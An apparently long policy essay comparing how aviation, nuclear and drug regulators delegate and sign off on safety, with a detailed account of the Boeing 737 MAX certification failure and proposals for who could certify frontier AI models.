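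Delegation can also make the shortage of expertise worse. An engineer who never makes a finding on a new flight-control system loses the chance to learn how it works, and is then less able to check the next one. A Senate Commerce Committee report, which drew on seven named whistleblowers from the FAA and industry, found that the FAA was often understaffed and at times unable to certify complex systems, according to AirInsight's *Whistleblower report critical of FAA oversight on Boeing*. Seven people who came forward with complaints can't show how common the problem was. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* also lists the FAA's trouble recruiting, keeping and training inspectors, and its heavy reliance on delegation.

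The FAA has good reasons to delegate most findings, but it needs to keep enough of the hard ones to stay competent, and at Boeing it lost track of which findings were the hard ones.

### How an outside signer learns the facts

A regulator that keeps the decision for itself still has to find out what is happening at the sites it regulates. The NRC does this partly by stationing staff, called resident inspectors, at every operating nuclear plant, normally at least two per site. The plant's owner must give them free office space and the same immediate access that its regular employees have, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. Employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

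On an ordinary day, a resident inspector might visit the control room, read the overnight fault reports, sit in on the managers' planning meeting and watch a test of an emergency pump. The inspector chooses what to look at, so managers can't prepare only the parts they expect someone to see. Inspectors pass their findings to the NRC's regional office but don't decide on the licence. The agency can order a shutdown. The NRC also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, normally to seven years, because people who share a workplace can become reluctant to criticise each other.

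Inspectors can miss serious problems even when they are based on site. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and the plant's resident inspectors had not recognised the warning signs.

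An inspector at an AI company would need the same access as the developer's own researchers. The inspector would need to use the model without its safeguards, read test results and incident reports as they come in, and search logs without telling anyone which ones. Some AI companies have promised to let outside assessors work inside them. A visitor who sees only a finished summary, however honest, is in a much weaker position than a resident inspector, because the developer has already chosen which results to include.

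### Who could sign for an AI model

No government licenses AI safety engineers. They need no particular degree or exam, and there is no professional register from which a regulator could remove them. Much of the relevant expertise is also inside the few companies that build frontier models, so an AI regulator would face a worse version of the FAA's problem, without the FAA's decades of experience in certification.

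A government could start without a whole profession by copying the senior operator's licence, which shows that someone knows one particular plant. It could examine candidates on a single developer's models, tests and shutdown procedures, and include a simulated emergency. It would need experts to set the exam, but it could borrow some from the developer. The NRC lets plant owners draft their operators' exams and then reviews them.

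A company officer is the easiest signer to appoint. The officer could see test results the day they arrive, question the people who ran the tests and stop a launch within hours. The developer wouldn't have to share its secrets with an outsider, and the officer could cover internal deployment, which outsiders may not know about. But the officer might own shares in the company, and would report to executives who want to launch. An AI officer with a reputation for refusing launches would also have only a handful of possible employers, all of them developers, whereas a Qualified Person who falls out with one manufacturer can look for work at many others.

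Copying the Qualified Person's legal duty would help a little. A law could make the officer personally responsible, entitle them to staff and records, and require the company to tell the regulator if it replaced them. But a Qualified Person has a much narrower task, which is to check that a batch matches what the regulator has already approved. They don't have to decide whether the drug itself is safe. An officer who signs for a new AI model, with no regulator's approval behind it, would have to do both.

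An accredited private verifier would have more distance from the developer. Some US bills would give such firms a formal role. A verifier could test models from several developers, notice when one of them was unusually careless, and pay better salaries than a government can. But if developers choose the verifier and pay its fees, a strict firm could lose customers to a lenient one.

European manufacturers of high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a private body that a government has approved. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse held one for breast implants that it was secretly filling with cheap industrial silicone. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence before auditors arrived. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received the company's implants before French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

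Better rules can reduce the problem. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally picked and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could do the same with AI verifiers, although a judgement about what a model might do is much harder to recheck than a smoke reading.

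A public body would have no stake in the launch and could back its refusal with the law. It could also combine the developer's evidence with classified information about hostile states or biological weapons, which a private firm might never see. Like the FAA and the NRC, it would struggle to hire and keep experts, and politicians could replace its leaders. It might also be slow, and a developer could have a newer model ready before the last review ended. The UK's AI Security Institute at least shows that a government can build a team able to test frontier models.

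The best arrangement is probably to split sign-off between a public body and a company officer. The public body could approve each model that is substantially more capable than the last, using on-site inspectors and private verifiers that it assigns and pays. The officer could then certify that each update and new service stays within that approval, much as a Qualified Person certifies each batch of a medicine. The public body would have few enough decisions for a modest staff to handle, and the hardest judgement would be left to people who don't depend on the developer for their salaries.

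Personal liability would also be fairer under this division. We can reasonably punish an officer who certifies an update that failed a required test, but it would be much harder to justify punishing someone for signing that a new model was "safe" if nobody had defined "safe". Sensible candidates might turn down a job with that risk, and whoever accepted it might refuse to sign anything, or sign and hope nothing went wrong.

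## Writing the acceptance criteria

A rule that a product must be "safe" gives a signer very little to check. Nobody can build an aircraft that will never crash, so someone has to decide which dangers count and how unlikely each one must be. Aviation regulators mainly limit how probable each danger may be. Nuclear regulators use probabilities too, and also require long lists of tests on the finished plant, while drug regulators mostly specify how companies must run their experiments. All three revised their criteria after something went badly wrong, and the criteria work best against the kinds of failure regulators have already seen.

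### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The main US rule on airliner systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers almost everything from the autopilot to the hydraulics. Its oldest idea is that designers must assume any single part can fail on any flight and make sure that no such failure causes a catastrophe. That was enough while aircraft were simple. The FAA added numerical criteria in *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), a guidance document for manufacturers, warning that aircraft had become so complex that engineers sometimes struggled to judge the effects of a failure from conventional analysis, tests and past data.

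A manufacturer now starts by listing "failure conditions", such as the loss of every airspeed display in the cockpit. It sorts them by their worst effect, and the more severe the effect, the less likely the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the current probability limits. Meeting them is one accepted way to comply with the rule, but not the only one.

| Class | Worst effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
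|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

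The word "about" allows some margin because the FAA accepts that failure data are imprecise, so a catastrophic condition with a calculated probability of three in a billion can still pass. The ban on single failures allows almost none. If the failure of one part could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer cannot make that part acceptable by calculating that it will almost never fail.

The billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation regulator, which was helping to certify the supersonic airliner, took the rate of severe accidents from all causes as about one per million flight hours. It estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused about 10 percent of them, or one per 10 million hours, and decided that Concorde should do no worse than that. At first the limit applied to all the catastrophic failure conditions added together, which meant analysing every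 hazard on the aircraft to find the total. The regulator found this impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Airlines had been carrying passengers for more than 40 years by then, and had flown jets since 1952, so the accident rate was based on a long record. The 10 percent was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, the total risk would be three times what the British had intended. The FAA adopted the figures in 1982 and has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It also says they are not targets for the accident rate.

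A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7 percent chance of ever happening in that fleet. This is roughly what the FAA means when it says that a catastrophic failure should not be expected during the whole life of all aircraft of one type. But with 100 conditions at the limit, we would expect seven or eight accidents, so the fleet is only safe if most conditions are much less likely than the rule allows.

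Nobody can test for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can measure. Suppose that two computers can each keep an aircraft under control, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. If 1 percent of failures have a cause that affects both computers, such as a leak that drips onto them, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

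Hidden failures cause a similar problem, because a backup may already be broken when it is needed. For hidden failures that a manufacturer can't eliminate, the FAA suggests that the failure rate multiplied by the time a fault could go unnoticed should be no more than one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

### What the billion leaves out

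The calculation covers parts that fail at random, at rates someone has measured. It is much less useful for software, which doesn't wear out but can contain a mistake from the day it is written. The FAA says that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. For these systems, it accepts a disciplined process for writing and checking the software, with more checking where a malfunction would do more harm. If the manufacturer chooses too low a severity class, as Boeing did for a hazard on the 737 MAX, the system gets both a looser limit and a less thorough review.

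The FAA also doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of pilot error. If a manufacturer relies on the crew to deal with a failure, it has to check that they will notice the warning and have time to respond. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists judge this together, sometimes with tests in a simulator. If they decide that the crew can reasonably cope, the analysis makes the large assumption that the crew will, even though its calculations run to nine decimal places.

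According to the FAA, a calculated failure probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience in service shows that the failure can happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the regulation, partly to reduce risks that had appeared in accidents and incidents, and added requirements on hidden failures. In its guidance, the FAA now puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond, because Congress asked for this in its 2020 reform law.

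### How the NRC chose its safety goals

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made it much harder for the NRC to avoid the question "how safe is safe enough?" The agency published an action plan in 1980, proposed safety goals in 1982, evaluated a revised version for two years, and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

The NRC's policy sets limits on the risk from a nuclear plant relative to the other risks people face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first limit came to about 5 in 10 million a year. The cancer limit was about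 2 in a million. The 0.1 percent was a judgement about what the public should have to accept, and many people in the industry argued for 1 percent.

These goals are hard to apply directly, because an engineer can't easily estimate how a new pump changes a neighbour's risk of cancer. The NRC therefore limits the likelihood of events that would have to happen before neighbours were harmed. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and breaks down. Since 1998 the staff have also used a guideline of one in 100,000 for a large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can leave.

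Suppose a neighbour has a 3 percent chance of dying promptly from such a release. At one release per 100,000 years, the neighbour's risk is 3 in 10 million a year, below the goal of 5 in 10 million. A plant that meets the simpler limit should therefore meet the goal too, as long as the 3 percent figure is right.

The 1986 policy also suggested that the chance of a large release should be below one in a million a year. Nobody can tell whether a plant meets that limit without a definition of "large", and NRC staff tried for years to write one before giving up in 1993. The NRC still uses the figure when it reviews new designs.

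By 1986 US power reactors had been running for almost 30 years and had built up about 1,000 reactor-years, with one severe accident at a large commercial plant. That record was far too short to show whether core damage happened once in 10,000 reactor-years. Engineers had good records on pumps and valves, so they calculated the risk by combining the failure rates of the parts in each sequence of events that could lead to a meltdown. Aviation uses a similar method, with similar weaknesses.

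The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, compares the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same reactor design and the same owner. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, but after some recalculation the difference fell to a factor of two. The group also says that a backup shutdown system at plants designed by General Electric has been much less reliable in practice than the risk assessments assumed. The group is a critic of the industry and chose its examples accordingly. Even so, recalculation removed most of the difference between the two Tennessee plants, so much of it came from the analysts' choices and inputs.

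The NRC uses its safety goals mainly to guide other decisions, such as whether an existing plant should have to pay for an upgrade. The goals are not a regulation, so missing them doesn't by itself break the law. A new plant must meet much more concrete conditions before it can start.

### The 398 criteria at Vogtle

For each inspection, test or analysis that it lists in a combined licence, the NRC must write down the result that counts as a pass. For example, a criterion might require a particular valve to close within 30 seconds of a signal. The law requires the full set of checks and criteria to be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will run it, according to the licence and the law. The NRC therefore can't refuse at the end merely because it has thought of another requirement.

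Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to get through this process. Its licence, issued in 2012, had 875 entries. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, 819 came from the standard design, Westinghouse's AP1000, and 56 were specific to the site. During construction the NRC approved amendments that combined some entries and removed duplicates, leaving 398. The lower number doesn't show that the NRC relaxed its standards, but the amendments also changed the content of some entries. Anyone who relies on criteria written in advance should check who can change them later and whether those people have to explain the changes.

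Southern Nuclear, the company responsible for the plant, sent the NRC a notice each time it completed an item. The notice had to explain how the company had done the work and why the result met the criterion. NRC staff read every notice and rejected those without enough information. If the company later found something that undermined a completed item, as it did with three items, it had to tell the NRC and show that the plant still met the criterion.

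The NRC describes a more limited check than World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 3 approved to load fuel*, which reported that the NRC had independently verified all 398 criteria. Staff who read the company's notices did not check that the work had been done properly. Inspectors did that, but only for a selected sample. This is a sensible use of limited staff, since a regulator can't repeat every test, but it means the finding relied heavily on the company's honesty and competence.

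On 29 July 2022 Southern Nuclear told the NRC that it had completed every required item. The five commissioners had delegated the final decision to their staff in 2013, so Andrea Veil, who headed the reactor office, signed the finding on 3 August. The decision took only five days because the staff had been reviewing the items for years as the company finished them. The company could then load fuel, which it did that October.

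Veil (2022), in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*, told the commissioners that Southern Nuclear also had to comply with the operating limits and other licence conditions before it loaded fuel, and that the finding did not verify that it had done so. Bowman (2022), in *Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met*, told the company that the 398 criteria stopped being legal requirements once the NRC had made the finding. From then on, the operating limits and the rules on changes applied instead.

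Criteria like these are good for detecting where a plant differs from its design, but much worse for detecting a design based on the wrong facts. NRC inspectors sometimes found design problems of this kind at Vogtle. In November 2021, the NRC found that the company had failed to evaluate design inputs for some fittings that protect cables from electrical interference. It rated the problem as having very low safety significance.

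A wrong input can also be disastrous. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had prepared it for a tsunami about 6 metres high. In March 2011 the emergency generators started as intended after an earthquake, but then a wave of about 14 metres flooded most of them, and three reactors melted down. Testing the generators beforehand would have shown that they worked, but not how high a tsunami could be.

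### What counts as evidence that a drug works

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a new drug does what its label claims. Congress added this test in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. The 1938 law had required only evidence of safety. The FDA then commissioned a review of about 3,400 products from 1938 to 1962, and by 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had not noticed in 24 years of sales because patients often get better anyway and doctors credit the drug.

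The law defines substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including trials in people, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. The main trials behind an approval, called pivotal trials, usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. The company has to say in advance which outcome will count and how it will analyse the results.

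The usual standard allows a useless drug a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work. If a company could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and then pick the best, that chance would rise to about 40 percent, so the company has to choose the outcome in advance.

The FDA normally asked for two such trials, because the chance that a useless drug passes both is 1 in 1,600. Eyewire's *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals* traces this practice to the 1960s and a concern about chance results. Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA approve a drug on one trial with confirmatory evidence, and the agency has often done so, especially for cancer and rare diseases. More than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

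Approval on a single trial was an exception at the FDA until February 2026, when Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one adequate and well-controlled trial, plus confirmatory evidence, would normally be enough. Marty Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The confirmatory evidence can come from animal studies, other drugs of the same class, knowledge of how the drug works, or records of patients in ordinary care. A second trial also qualifies, and the FDA may still ask for one.

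The FDA proposes to consider factors including the design and persuasiveness of the trial, the strength of the other evidence, the seriousness of the disease, and whether a second trial would be ethical and practicable (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). The law itself hasn't changed (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*).

Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, that 100 of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. If the FDA requires one trial, it will approve 90 drugs that work and about 22 that don't. If it requires two, it will approve 81 that work and probably at most one that doesn't. The second trial removes nearly all of the useless drugs, but it also keeps nine that work from patients and delays the rest. Now suppose that the drugs have confirmatory evidence strong enough that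 half of the 1,000 work. With one trial, the FDA will then approve 450 that work and about 12 that don't. The new default is therefore risky unless the FDA insists on strong confirmatory evidence.

Makary argues, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, that one trial can have the same statistical power as two in some circumstances. He is right, since a company can run a larger trial and the FDA can demand a more convincing result. But a second trial also protects against errors that aren't due to chance, such as a badly chosen measure of pain or hospitals that treated unusual patients. A larger first trial would repeat those errors with more people.

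*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials also raised concerns about how the FDA had developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* includes the criticism that the policy is inconsistent with the FDA's recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence.

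### Weighing benefit against harm

The FDA can reject a drug that works, because it also weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. Reviewers have no formula for this and consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how much the drug helps, and whether doctors can manage its side effects. A drug that causes severe nausea and sometimes damages the heart might be acceptable for a deadly cancer but not for hay fever. Under aviation's limits, by contrast, a manufacturer can't argue for a higher chance of a crash because its aircraft is cheaper or flies to places that badly need air service.

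Drug trials are a poor way to find rare harms. For drugs that people will take for a long time for conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines suggest safety data on about 1,500 people. If none of them has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500, or up to 2,000 cases among a million users. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would probably not appear in the trials.

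Harms that take time to develop are also easy to miss. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999 after trials that were mostly short. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The difference appeared after about 18 months.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. In 1989 a large trial found that more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but nobody had tested the assumption that this would keep these patients alive.

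### Criteria for products without a track record

When regulators have to set limits before they have much experience, they usually start with strict ones and relax them later. If a manufacturer has too little data on a new kind of system, the FAA expects it to build extra caution into the design or the analysis. For example, the manufacturer might have to check a part more often than the calculation requires. It can then use data from service to justify longer intervals between checks. Drug trials follow the same pattern, starting with a low dose in a few dozen people and moving to thousands only if nothing serious goes wrong.

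Flights over oceans show how this can work over decades. From 1953 the US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case one engine failed. Jet engines turned out to be far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for. In 1985 the FAA began to allow flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 up to 180 minutes, for airlines and aircraft that met conditions on maintenance and reliability. The guideline for engine shutdowns in flight was about one per 20,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and about one per 50,000 for the 180-minute limit.

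The short limit set in 1953 kept passengers reasonably safe while airlines flew the hours that would justify a longer one, so nobody had to know in advance how reliable engines would become. The FAA could also shorten the limit again if an airline's engines began to fail more often. A similar approach could suit AI models, which have no long accident record.

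## How delegated sign-off failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing underrated the hazard of a fault in MCAS, a new piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Some of the company's authorized representatives had doubts about the software but raised them only inside Boeing. Two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people.

The most detailed account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and criticize both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but much of their evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and presentations. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel the FAA set up with members from the FAA, NASA and nine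 other aviation authorities. None of its FAA members had worked on approving the MAX.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the popular A320 airliner. The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engine casings produced extra lift that pushed it up further. Pilots would have felt the control column become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. US rules require the column to become heavier, so that pilots notice the approaching stall.

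The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it flew at too steep an angle. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the purpose was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

Airlines valued that consistency because they already had thousands of pilots who flew the 737 NG, and they didn't want to pay for simulator sessions before those pilots could fly the MAX. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million on that one customer. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Transportation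 Committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. The minutes include a warning that presenting it as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company and to tell outsiders that it was an addition to speed trim, an older system that also adjusts the tail automatically. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the group had simply decided to keep the name, and did not mention the plan for what to tell outsiders.

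### How MCAS grew during testing

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns that keep tightening, which airline pilots almost never make. This version activated only if the aircraft had both an unusually high g-force and a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

Test flights then showed similar handling problems near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved a redesign. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than half of the stabiliser's full nose-down travel. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall doesn't produce a high g-force. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a high angle-of-attack reading was now enough to activate MCAS.

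The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. The new limit also applied separately to each activation. If the pilot adjusted the tail with a switch on the control column, MCAS reset and could push the nose down again about five seconds later. If the sensor was faulty, this could repeat for the whole flight. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

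Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" during an extreme manoeuvre, but never as "catastrophic". The FAA allows a single broken part to cause a major failure, so the "major" rating let MCAS rely on one sensor. Indonesian accident investigators later noted that it also spared Boeing the more detailed failure analyses required for the worse classes.

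The "major" rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Under FAA guidance, Boeing could assume that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing staff included this finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing did not change the rating.

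The redesign gave Boeing a second chance to reconsider MCAS, but the joint review found that the company had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the system changed. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing did not analyse what would happen if a sensor failed in the new version. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken so long to respond. He said he had relied on the engineers' advice. None of those engineers reported to him, although he was responsible for approving the main design decisions.

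### What the FAA handed over and what it wasn't told

Early in a project, the manufacturer divides the work of showing that the aircraft meets the rules into certification plans, and the FAA chooses which to delegate. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, almost nine-tenths. JATR put the initial share at about 40 percent, but also found that the FAA delegated more plans as the project went on.

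There can be good reasons to delegate more over time. Once FAA engineers are satisfied that a system is ordinary, they can move on to something harder. But the FAA also delegated the safety documents for MCAS, which was becoming more dangerous during the project. The joint review recommended that the FAA add points at which it would review a system again if its design changed.

The FAA also agreed to keep MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 30 March 2016, within hours of the decision to redesign the system, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the manual. The officials who agreed knew only about the earlier, weaker version and learned about the redesign after the first crash. JATR concluded that removing MCAS from the draft manual left the FAA board that decides on pilot training unable to judge what training pilots needed.

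The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request. Prosecutors later said that Forkner learned about the expansion in November 2016, while flying a simulator, so he may have sent the request in good faith. They accused him of failing to correct what the FAA believed afterward. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. To avoid a trial, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022.

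### What the authorized representatives knew

At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test, and the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Boeing kept the one-sensor design. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the tail, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots in particular discounted the concerns. The company concluded there was "No real requirement violation", made minor adjustments and did not tell the FAA about the concerns.

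After the same flight, another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight it and over time end up with the tail badly out of position. This is roughly what happened in both crashes.

The representatives had asked the right questions well before the FAA approved the aircraft, so the failure did not come from a lack of expertise inside Boeing. But the colleagues who answered those questions had a schedule to keep. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the deadlines for first powering up the aircraft and for its first flight.

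Representatives had no duty to pass on their concerns to the FAA, and the system made it hard to do so. Before 2009, engineers who made findings for the FAA dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly because the FAA wanted fewer enquiries. A representative could ask the FAA how to show that a design met a rule, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that Boeing's procedures prevented representatives from communicating concerns freely. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees under the earlier system knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

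The MAX also had a faulty alert, which should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing told its software supplier that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet, because the software had tied it to a display sold as an extra. Boeing later blamed the supplier, although Boeing itself had tested and approved the software in 2015. A representative accepted a plan to delay the fix until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the first crash it had delivered about 200 MAX aircraft on which the alert did not work.

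The FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety. But it was part of the approved design, and Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, confirmed in 2019 that it had to work on every MAX. Boeing had therefore signed airworthiness certificates for aircraft that did not match the approved design.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives, who numbered about 1,500, about "undue pressure". Of the roughly 500 who responded, 39 percent perceived such pressure and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. That means about 200 people perceived undue pressure, or about 13 percent of all representatives at a minimum. The question covered potential pressure, so we can't conclude that these people approved designs they thought unsafe. Teal and Leverkuhn told the House Transportation Committee that they knew about the survey, and both dismissed the idea that undue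 pressure was a significant problem.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air with a refurbished left angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself and told the crew to flip the two switches that cut power to its motor. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

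The next crew therefore did not know that their colleagues had solved the problem. On 29 October MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots fought it and tried to understand several other alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Under the flight manual changes that the FAA ordered on 7 November, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves uncontrollably, which includes cutting the power to its motor. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, shortly after it left Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

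### Competing explanations

Boeing at first put some of the responsibility on the pilots. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said in April 2019 that the crews had not completely followed the procedures. In 2022 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, complained that Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

The crews made mistakes, but regulators certify aircraft for ordinary pilots who may be confused and frightened. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on the 737, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Boeing's test pilot had also responded too slowly in a simulator. The assumption that pilots would respond quickly best explains the design, because Boeing used it to justify both the "major" rating and the single sensor.

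The FAA is partly to blame for that assumption. JATR noted that Boeing relied on FAA guidance when it assumed that a pilot would immediately adjust the tail. An FAA engineer who reviewed MCAS might have applied the same guidance and accepted the same rating, so it isn't obvious that less delegation would have prevented the crashes.

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the joint review concluded that the extent of delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. It found that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The House Transportation Committee went further and called the delegation excessive. It also pointed to a 2015 settlement in which the FAA required the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit to stop advocating for the company. The FAA therefore knew before the MAX was finished that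 some of the people meant to represent it were representing Boeing.

I think the way delegation cut off the flow of information mattered more than the number of plans the FAA handed over.

If the FAA had kept all 91 plans, it would still have been reviewing documents that Boeing hadn't updated. Even with every plan delegated, it might have stopped the design if it had received the 2015 email about the single sensor.

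Deliberate concealment explains some of the missing information, particularly about the redesign and the pilots' manual. But Teal approved MCAS without knowing how it worked, so he had nothing to hide. Boeing was also legally allowed to leave out some information. It confirmed to the committee that it had no record of giving the FAA the documents that described the 10-second test, and said it was not required to provide them.

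The regulator also had weaknesses. JATR found that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of staff, which may have left too few specialists on the project, and that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft. The officials who assessed the design worked separately from those who assessed pilot training, so neither group had complete information about MCAS. In some cases FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, though only a quarter of the safety staff took part.

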